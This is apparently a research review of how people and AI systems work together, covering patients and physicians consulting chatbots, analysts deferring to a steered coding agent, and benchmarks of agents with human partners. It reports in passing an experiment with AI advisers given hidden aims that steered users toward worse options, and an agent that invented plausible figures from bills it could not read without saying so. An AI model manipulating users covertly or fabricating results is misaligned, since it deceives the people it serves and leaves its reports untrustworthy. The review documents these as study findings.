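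*ChatBench* found similar losses with exam questions. Participants could ask the model about a multiple-choice question however they liked. Users repeated the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. In over 300 conversations, the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Users had often asked a related but ambiguous question, for example by leaving out a number needed to solve a maths problem.

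Most of this loss came before the model's answer, whereas in the Oxford study more came after it. This is probably because it is easier to copy an answer letter (A to D) than to choose between several possible illnesses.

Users lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 57% of questions and raised it on 15%. They lowered the weaker Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 39% of questions and raised it on 44%.

This seems to contradict Riedl and Weidmann, who found in the same data that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. But the two analyses use different scores for the models working alone, with the models 25 points apart in *ChatBench* and 32 points apart in Riedl and Weidmann's analysis. *ChatBench* let the models answer in free text, and GPT-4o does much better on mathematics that way than when it has to reply with a single letter. Whether the users in *ChatBench* helped or hurt GPT-4o may therefore depend on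 how researchers test it alone.

### Early guesses

The model gives Ruth some stretches for a strained calf. When she later mentions getting out of breath on the stairs, it suggests that this is because she has been resting her leg. Her breathlessness is another important fact, but the model has interpreted it to fit its first guess.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user supplies every fact, but gradually. They split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising into small pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the first piece was the question of how long a boy would need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces gave how fast he made snowballs, how many he wanted and how fast they melted.

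Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they saw it all at once. Models given the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the facts over several messages rather than from rewording them. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the loss.

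The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best runs scored 16% lower, and the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They tended to give complete answers early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their mistaken attempts.

| GPT-4o, four of the six tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
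| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then a final message repeating everything | 76.6 |

Even after a complete recap, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it got the same pieces in a fresh conversation. A user whose chat has gone wrong would probably do better to collect the facts and start a new chat.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own replies mislead it. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right answer, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. The average gain over all tasks was under three points. Removing the replies helped a lot when the model had to call software tools but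 hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful.

These experiments show how models handle scattered facts, but not how much accuracy real users lose. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than people did.

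### Choosing from the model's suggestions

Ruth asks what else could be wrong. The model lists a strain, a cyst behind the knee and a blood clot. She settles on the strain, which sounds most likely and least alarming, and goes to bed.

In the Oxford study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if users had picked from the suggestions at random. This is partly due to how people weigh an AI's opinion, but a user who doesn't know which signs distinguish a strain from a clot also needs the model to explain them.

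The form of the advice matters to professionals too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than those without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant.

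### Physicians with a chatbot

Medical training doesn't reliably prevent this loss of accuracy. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning and diagnoses without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while the median score was 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for those who couldn't. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups of physicians runs from a 4-point loss with GPT-4 to an 8-point gain.

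That 92% came from only three runs, with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The physicians had no such prompt, and 29 of the 50 had never used chatbots or used them less than once a month. Poor prompting is therefore a plausible explanation, and so is physicians dismissing correct suggestions, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither.

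The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it took place in late 2023 and later results are more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on treatment and follow-up rather than diagnosis. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial, found synergy, as students with a model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also reports a gain in accuracy, but physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted the model's correct advice only 64% of the time.

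### Whether the model-alone score is fair

One objection to these comparisons is that people had already done much of the work in the model-alone condition. Doctors wrote the Oxford scenarios, but nobody writes a summary for Ruth that mentions both her flight and her breathlessness. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had curated and summarised their cases, so their trial didn't test skills such as interviewing a patient.

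The objection is right that the model-alone score is a ceiling for what a model could do with a well-prepared case, not a measure of how an AI doctor would perform. But the score still helps show where information gets lost. The Oxford participants worked from the same scenarios as the models, so they had the facts they left out in front of them.

Other comparisons avoid the problem. The Oxford control group had the same scenarios but no model, and did at least as well as the participants who used one. Laban and Hayashi's bulleted lists contained the same pieces of information as their gradual conversations, so a tidier case can't explain the difference in results between them. The most realistic test keeps the same patients and model and changes only how the model conducts the conversation.

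### Models that ask questions

Breda, Yousif and colleagues ran such a test at Google (*SymptomAI*, 2026). Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people with real symptoms talked to one of five agents, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as right if the true diagnosis was among its top five, and by that measure the interviewing agents were 27.6% more accurate on average. Agents that followed a doctor's standard questions reached 77.5% and agents that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

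This is strong evidence that asking questions recovers some of the facts users leave out. The true diagnoses came from participants' reports of what a doctor had told them. This adds errors, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the agents.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), some people used agents that led them through preparing for an appointment, and others used a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the conversations with the agents as more comprehensive, and people who used the agents more often felt ready for the visit.

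Newer models also seem to cope somewhat better with scattered facts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, spreading an instruction over several messages lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points, Grok 4.5's by 16 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 14. Grok had the highest score on full instructions but not the smallest loss, so general ability isn't a reliable guide to how much a model will lose. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5 lost more than GPT-4o between the first question and the next, falling from 75 points to 59 while GPT-4o fell from 58 to 50. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, though.

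Training aimed at the problem may do more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that such training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on arithmetic problems. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because models have the ability but misread what the user means. It reports that adding a second model to rewrite the user's vague messages as explicit instructions reduced the loss.

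These improvements all affect only the steps up to the model's answer. *SymptomAI* scored the agents' lists, not what participants concluded from them, and in the Oxford study more than half of the loss in accuracy at identifying conditions came after the model had replied. An agent that asked Ruth about recent travel and shortness of breath would probably put a clot at the top of its list, but she would still have to believe it and go to hospital that night.

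## Why people ignore good AI advice and accept bad advice

Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, as when the AI correctly tells Ruth to go to hospital tonight and she goes to bed instead. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when it wrongly tells her she has strained her calf and she does the stretches. The same person can do both, so urging people to trust AI either more or less may replace one mistake with the other.

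Underreliance raises the spoiling rate because people change the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and overreliance lowers the correction rate because they leave its wrong answers alone.

The terms underreliance and overreliance apply only when a question has a right answer, and many decisions don't have one. Suppose Ruth recovers from her clot and has to decide whether to keep taking blood thinners after the first few months. The drugs make another clot less likely but bleeding more likely, and sensible patients choose differently depending on which risk worries them more. If Ruth simply does what the AI recommends, the AI has made the choice for her, even though she hasn't made a mistake. This is deferral, which means letting the AI make a decision that is formally the person's, whether or not it has a right answer.

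### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested how 227 radiologists use AI advice. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs, and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and used only the image.

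Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared participants' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. Each participant worked under all four experimental conditions in random order. In one version of the experiment, they read every patient's X-ray four times, at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

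Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse on average by seeing more of it, since they can ignore whatever adds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes that best explained the radiologists' answers. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

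The harm comes from people treating overlapping evidence as independent. They also give the AI too little weight, but Agarwal and colleagues show that if this were their only mistake, the AI's help would still improve diagnoses, just by less than it could.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient has a disease that half of all similar patients have. The doctor's estimate is 70% and the AI's is 20%. Each figure correctly reflects the evidence behind it.

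If the two used entirely separate evidence, the doctor can combine them by multiplying odds. The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, and multiplying them works here because the starting odds are even:

(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12.

Odds of 7 to 12 are a probability of 7/19, or about 37%.

But if the AI had already used everything the doctor knew, along with other evidence, the right answer is 20%. The AI's figure includes the doctor's reasons for suspecting the disease, which the other evidence outweighed, so a doctor who answers 37% has counted her own evidence twice.

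| What the two parties used | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Entirely separate evidence | 37% |
| The AI used all the doctor's evidence and more | 20% |
| The doctor used all the AI's evidence and more | 70% |

The two probabilities alone don't tell the doctor which row applies. She would have to know what the AI looked at.

Underweighting the AI makes the error larger in this case. If the doctor treats the evidence as separate and also gives the AI only half its proper weight, she takes the square root of its odds, which turns 1/4 into 1/2. Her combined odds are then 7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6, a probability of about 54%. She would conclude that the patient probably has the disease when the correct probability may be 20%.

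Agreement can mislead her too. Suppose she and the AI both estimate 70% based on the same shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will be overconfident, because the odds become 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84%.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these mistakes, most patients should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on what the AI predicts. Few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more patients would benefit from having a radiologist and the AI work together if radiologists used the advice correctly, so training might be worthwhile.

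The researchers don't settle whether the radiologists reason badly about probabilities or reason well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. If they have the wrong idea, telling them what information the AI did and didn't have might help. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier that gave only probabilities. A radiologist could ask a modern chatbot whether it had taken a particular shadow into account, although the answer might not be reliable.

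### Deferral on questions without a right answer

Radiologists held on to their own opinions too firmly, but analysts working with an agent gave theirs up easily or never formed any. The usual assumption, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), is that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026).

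Researchers asked 50 professional analysts to spend about an hour with Claude Code evaluating a fictional farming cooperative's advice service for farmers. All of the analysts worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4% before extending the service to all its farms.

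Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions the analysts had to make, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how productivity changed on farms with and without the service |
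| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 3%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by about 2%, and the service passes the board's test on the first measure but fails it on the second. Both measures are valid, but a cooperative short of land would care more about yield per hectare, while one short of money would care more about yield per unit of cost.

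For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. An analyst who took no notice of the agent would have agreed with a coin flip 50% of the time. If the agent settles a share s of the decisions and the analysts settle the rest for themselves, the expected agreement is

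s + (1 − s)/2,

which is 86% when s is 72%. In effect, the agent settled nearly three quarters of these decisions and the analysts a little over a quarter.

The agent's leaning also affected analysts who had already taken a side. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The agent's leaning had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the service when their agent favoured that option, but the p-value was 0.069. If the leaning had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The leaning also did not clearly make analysts more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate.

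But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Its leanings on those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The result is plausible, though, because an analyst who has accepted the agent's measure, method and weighting will often have only one reasonable recommendation left.

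The analysts were mostly judging one side's case, which is a poor way to choose between two defensible options. The agent would have made an equally honest case for the other option if the coin had landed differently, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose that option. KIberblick reports that for 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Experts should change their minds when they hear a good argument, but the trial can't separate analysts who found the arguments convincing from those who just went along.

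### What people notice about the AI's influence

Most of the analysts didn't seem to notice how much the agent had influenced them. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

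The 15% should be read with care, because people who are asked why they chose a statistical method normally give a reason for the method, not where they heard of it. An analyst who left out the agent had not necessarily forgotten its part or hidden it. But a manager reading these explanations couldn't tell which decisions the analyst had thought through. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

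According to KIberblick, analysts who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. 凤凰网 reports that the agent's influence did not reliably vary with research experience, education or trust in AI, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences.

People also misjudge how much things other than AI influence them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices swayed their valuations as much as they swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

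People can also think well of AI advice that makes their choices worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim to promote a worse option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the adviser with the hidden aim helpful, as did 79% when it also used established persuasion techniques. Following such advice is overreliance, because a better option existed, and users' satisfaction with the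 AI would barely have revealed the problem.

### How far the analysts' trial applies to ordinary work

The agent in the analysts' trial was told to argue for one side, so its leanings were probably stronger than an ordinary agent's. But ordinary agents have leanings too. KIberblick reports that when the agent wasn't assigned a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, this could have a worse effect than the coin flips did, because a model's own preferences would push all the analysts in the same direction, while the coin flips pushed them in different ones. If ten teams used the same model and reached the same conclusion, their agreement could look like strong evidence but mostly reflect the model's preferences.

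The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The late date matters little for the main finding, because no plausible choice of analysis could produce a 72-point effect if there were no real effect. It matters more for borderline results, such as the effect on the final recommendation.

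The trial also used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. An agricultural economist would probably have held more firmly to their own views about yield per hectare.

Deferring to the agent may still have been better than working without it. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to work without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort, but a difference this large suggests that the agent prevented many errors. The comparison doesn't show how much the analysts improved on what the agent would have done alone.

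The same agent can therefore make an analysis sounder but less the analyst's own. A reviewer who looks only for errors would notice only the first change, because choosing yield per hectare is not an error.

### Physicians with a failing AI

Deferring to an AI does more obvious harm when its answers are wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI that has worked well begins to fail. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

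The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers controlled the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

The same participants showed underreliance when the AI was usually right and overreliance when it was always wrong. In the first block, they were right 81% of the time, about 9 points less than the AI, so they must have rejected nearly one in ten of its right answers, and more if they also corrected any wrong ones. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they were right 58% of the time and accepted the AI's error the other 42%.

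Half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings don't seem to have become harder. From the second block on, people with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it. If doctors overseeing a malfunctioning AI performed the same way, they would prevent many of its errors, but their patients would be better off if they worked without it.

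After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. An AI that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is always right, because people can do the opposite of what it recommends, but the participants would have had to notice the pattern to do this.

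Instead, many participants began to doubt themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to blame themselves for disagreements with the AI. A real malfunction would usually be less extreme. It might affect only some kinds of patient, which would make it harder to notice, or develop over months, which would give people more time to spot it.

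Greater skill may not prevent overreliance. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used automated detection. They may have looked less carefully at areas the software hadn't marked, but six readers are too few to support a general rule.

### Who should answer first

A common proposal for reducing overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency of people's judgement to shift towards the first figure or opinion they encounter. Someone who has already examined the evidence should be able to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

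The heart-sound trial tested this by randomly assigning participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. Answering first didn't improve final accuracy overall. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the opposite. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the margin of error on that 12.5-point difference is about 14 points. The trial doesn't support answering first, and is only weak evidence that answering first reduces accuracy.

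The radiology experiment gives a similar result. In one version, the radiologists always judged a case without the AI first, then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. This fits their explanation of the mistakes, because a doctor who answers before using the AI can still count overlapping evidence twice when she revises her answer.

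On 77% of the decisions in the analysts' trial, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick. Analysts who had already taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, so forming a view first may make people somewhat less likely to defer. But nobody assigned them to do this, and those who did may have known or cared more about that decision. Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't test whether making everyone form a view first would reduce deferral.

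Whether people form their own view before seeing the AI's advice may matter more for judgement calls than for diagnoses. A doctor listening to a heartbeat forms an impression without being asked, but an analyst may never think about how to weight the farms unless prompted. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest having agents ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option. Hearing the arguments would at least give the analyst options to compare.

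Answering first also records what the person thought without the AI, which is useful even if it doesn't improve the final answers. Suppose doctors are right about 80% of heart sounds on their own, and their errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, the two agree on 74% of cases, with both right in 72% and both wrong in 2%. If the AI's accuracy falls to zero, they agree on only 20%. A hospital that tracked how often they agree would see the failure quickly, even if hardly any of its doctors noticed it. Asking for a first answer takes extra time, but the hospital could do it for a random sample of cases.

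## What people give an agent that its training cannot

The doctors in those trials had much the same evidence as the AI, so most of them had little to add. Someone who hands a job to an agent usually has knowledge that the agent lacks. The owner of the small firm might give it private information, such as that her office always pays a certain customer's refunds first. She might give it know-how that any bookkeeper could have supplied, such as how to split a part payment between two invoices. Or she might correct the agent by stopping it when she notices it paying disputed bills.

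A later model may learn the bookkeeping in training, and a second agent or an automatic test may catch the disputed bills in her place. But a decision she made this morning can't be in the agent's training data, so the agent can learn of it only from her or from a record such as an email.

### A flawless worker with a missing fact

Suppose a client asks a perfectly skilled designer for a logo. The designer draws two that are equally good by every professional standard, but the client would accept only one of them and hasn't said which. The designer has to guess and will be right half the time. More skill wouldn't improve those odds, but the client could raise them to 100% by saying which logo they want.

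Training can improve the guess if clients tend to agree. If 70% of them prefer plain logos, a designer who has learned this will be right 70% of the time. If a share p of clients want the most popular option, the best guess succeeds with probability p, and asking the client raises the chance of success by 1 − p. A job with several such choices is much harder to guess. With three independent choices and p = 70% for each, the designer gets the whole job right 0.7³, or 34%, of the time.

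This shows that even a perfect worker can need a user, but not how often. Many jobs don't depend on an unstated preference, and an agent with access to the client's old emails may find that she has rejected every ornate logo she was offered. The designer could also send both versions and let her pick, which is easy for a logo but not for a building.

### Agents with a simulated partner

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with agents that had a partner. The partner could answer questions, comment on drafts, and approve or block actions, but normally did so only when the agent asked. The 397 tasks covered customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, as well as coding, research proposals and bargaining. In one task, a customer wants to move to the cheapest flight the following day. The agent working alone kept the customer in business class,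 but with a partner it asked about the cabin and learned that the customer wanted economy.

GPT-4.1 simulated the human partner, so no real person took part. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. The figures below are averages over the six kinds of task.

| Agent's model | Solved alone | Solved with partner | Gain in points | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 36% | 16.9 | 28% |
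| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 24% | 13.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 21% | 8.9 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 20% | 2.5 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.2 | under 1% |

The last column is the share of tasks an agent failed alone but solved with the partner. It overstates the help because it ignores tasks the agent solved alone but failed with the partner. DeepSeek-V3 solved six of the 30 research tasks alone and six different ones with the partner. Each agent attempted each task only once per arrangement, so some of these successes were probably luck and might also have come from a second attempt alone. The net gain is a fairer measure because lucky and unlucky changes tend to cancel out.

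Llama, by far the weakest model, couldn't use the help. On coding tasks, the partner took 41% of the steps, but Llama produced gradable work only 36% of the time and solved no more tasks than it had alone. On research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 consulted its partner very little and submitted proposals for 87% of the tasks, none of which passed.

The gains mostly reflect private information. In 221 of the 397 tasks, the main difficulty was a fact or requirement that the partner knew and the agent didn't. Wu and colleagues also screened out tasks that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could have completed as well alone. The benchmark therefore measures how much a partner helps an agent that lacks something, but can't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

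The best form of help depended on what was missing. When the partner had unstated requirements, answering GPT-4.1's questions fixed 29% of its failures, compared with 17% for commenting on its drafts. It seems better to learn a requirement before starting than from a rejected draft. When the work needed repeated checking, commenting on drafts fixed 31% of failures, compared with 14% for answering questions.

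In a further test, the partner volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for a question. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52% to 64% in coding and from 67% to 70% in research, but it failed 13 tasks that it had solved when the partner waited to be asked. A model reviewed those failures and classified seven as caused by information that came too early and six as caused by redundant or distracting input.

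Wu and colleagues also tried four models as the partner on 60 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 15% of these alone and between 27% and 40% with a partner, depending on which model played it, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular simulator. Real users may also leave out facts, as the Oxford participants did when they described their symptoms.

### Experts who take over

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested two models from 2025 working with real experts on tasks in a code editor. In one arrangement, an expert watched the agent, took over the mouse and keyboard when it went wrong, and then handed control back. In the other, the agent could ask for help and the expert did what it asked. The results below are for tasks that required a series of operations.

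| | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 27% | 7% |
| Solved when the agent could ask for help | 33% | 13% |
| Solved when the expert could take over | 73% | 67% |
| Requests per task | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Takeovers per task | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Expert's working time per task with takeover | 48 seconds | 62 seconds |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 tasks. If so, GPT-5 completed only one more task when it could ask for help. On simpler tasks, takeover raised both models to 100%, while neither model ever asked for help. Because the agents asked so rarely, the results for asking are weak evidence of how useful the expert's help would have been.

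There is a different reason for caution about the large gains from takeover, which is that the expert was doing part of the job. Across all the programs in the benchmark, people working by hand averaged 83 seconds on a longer task and 15 seconds on a simpler one. The experts spent 48 to 62 seconds per task rescuing agents on the longer tasks and 16 to 21 seconds on the simpler ones, not counting time spent watching. The editor's tasks may take longer than the benchmark average. Even so, an expert who works this way may save little or no time, and the 100% success rate on the simpler tasks mainly shows that an expert can do them.

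### Know-how written in advance

A person can also help an agent without being present while it works. Many agents can open "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills supplied by human contributors improve an agent's work. The current version has 87 tasks in fields from hydrology to finance, and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, some of which use 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

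With the guidance, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain in the first version, from February 2026, was 16.2 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

The guidance helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software (11.6). Li and colleagues suggest that models see fewer specialised scientific procedures in training, which would fit with the guidance supplying know-how they lack. Tasks with compact guidance gained 19 points, while those with the most exhaustive documentation gained 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks the guidance made results worse, for example by leading the agent to use a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

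The average gain overstates how much guidance would help with a randomly chosen office task. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with guidance, and the organisers rejected any task where guidance made no measurable difference. The organisers also screened the task instructions for AI-written text but don't describe screening the guidance, some of which may have been written with AI help.

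Li and colleagues then asked agents to write their own guidance. One session read the task and wrote instructions, and a fresh session used them to do the work.

| Agent | No guidance | Its own guidance | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

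The comparison leaves open whether models can write down what they need to know. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the guidance it had written, so the contents can't have made any difference. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the session writing guidance before it had produced an answer. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that agents wrote this guidance after seeing the task and used it immediately, so the comparison doesn't test whether they can write instructions for jobs they haven't seen.

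Some of the guidance that agents wrote was wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, an agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and added a conversion. Everything else in the session that followed was correct, but the reported mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written guidance for that task warned against assuming millimetres.

That warning is useful know-how, but it also nearly gives away the catch in the task. Li and colleagues rejected guidance that contained expected outputs or exact solution commands. They also found that the most helpful guidance often included the file formats that the automatic tests checked for. In an office, a colleague would need to tell a new employee similar things, such as which columns the monthly report must have. Such know-how is partly private information about how one office works.

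### Dividing a job between a person and an agent

A person can also do the part of a job that an agent can't. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agents, running on models from 2025 or earlier, on the same 16 tasks. The tasks included analysing data, designing a logo and copying figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged about $25 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs were estimated. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible numbers and didn't mention it.

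The researchers then paired a worker with an agent called Manus on a data analysis task that Manus had failed because it got stuck looking for the right files. When the worker found the files first, without an answer key, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the worker alone. The task was chosen because Manus had failed it, so this demonstration doesn't establish how much time such teams usually save.

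Wang and colleagues also tried giving agents a description of how a person had done the task. This solved the problem with the bills, because the agent copied the person's method of going through them one at a time. It didn't help Manus find its files. Manus could probably already work out what to do but couldn't carry it out, so it needed someone to do the step for it.

The freelancers used AI in about a quarter of their own workflows. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who gave it whole tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. But the slower group contained only about three workflows, and Wang and colleagues suspect these workers knew less about the tasks.

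### Leaked answers and second tries

In several of these experiments, the helper knew things that would have counted as part of the answer. Suppose an agent guesses at random on a question with four options, and a helper with the answer key says only "wrong" after each mistake. The agent's chance of having found the answer rises from 25% after one guess to 50% after two and 100% by the fourth, so the helper has added 75 percentage points without explaining anything.

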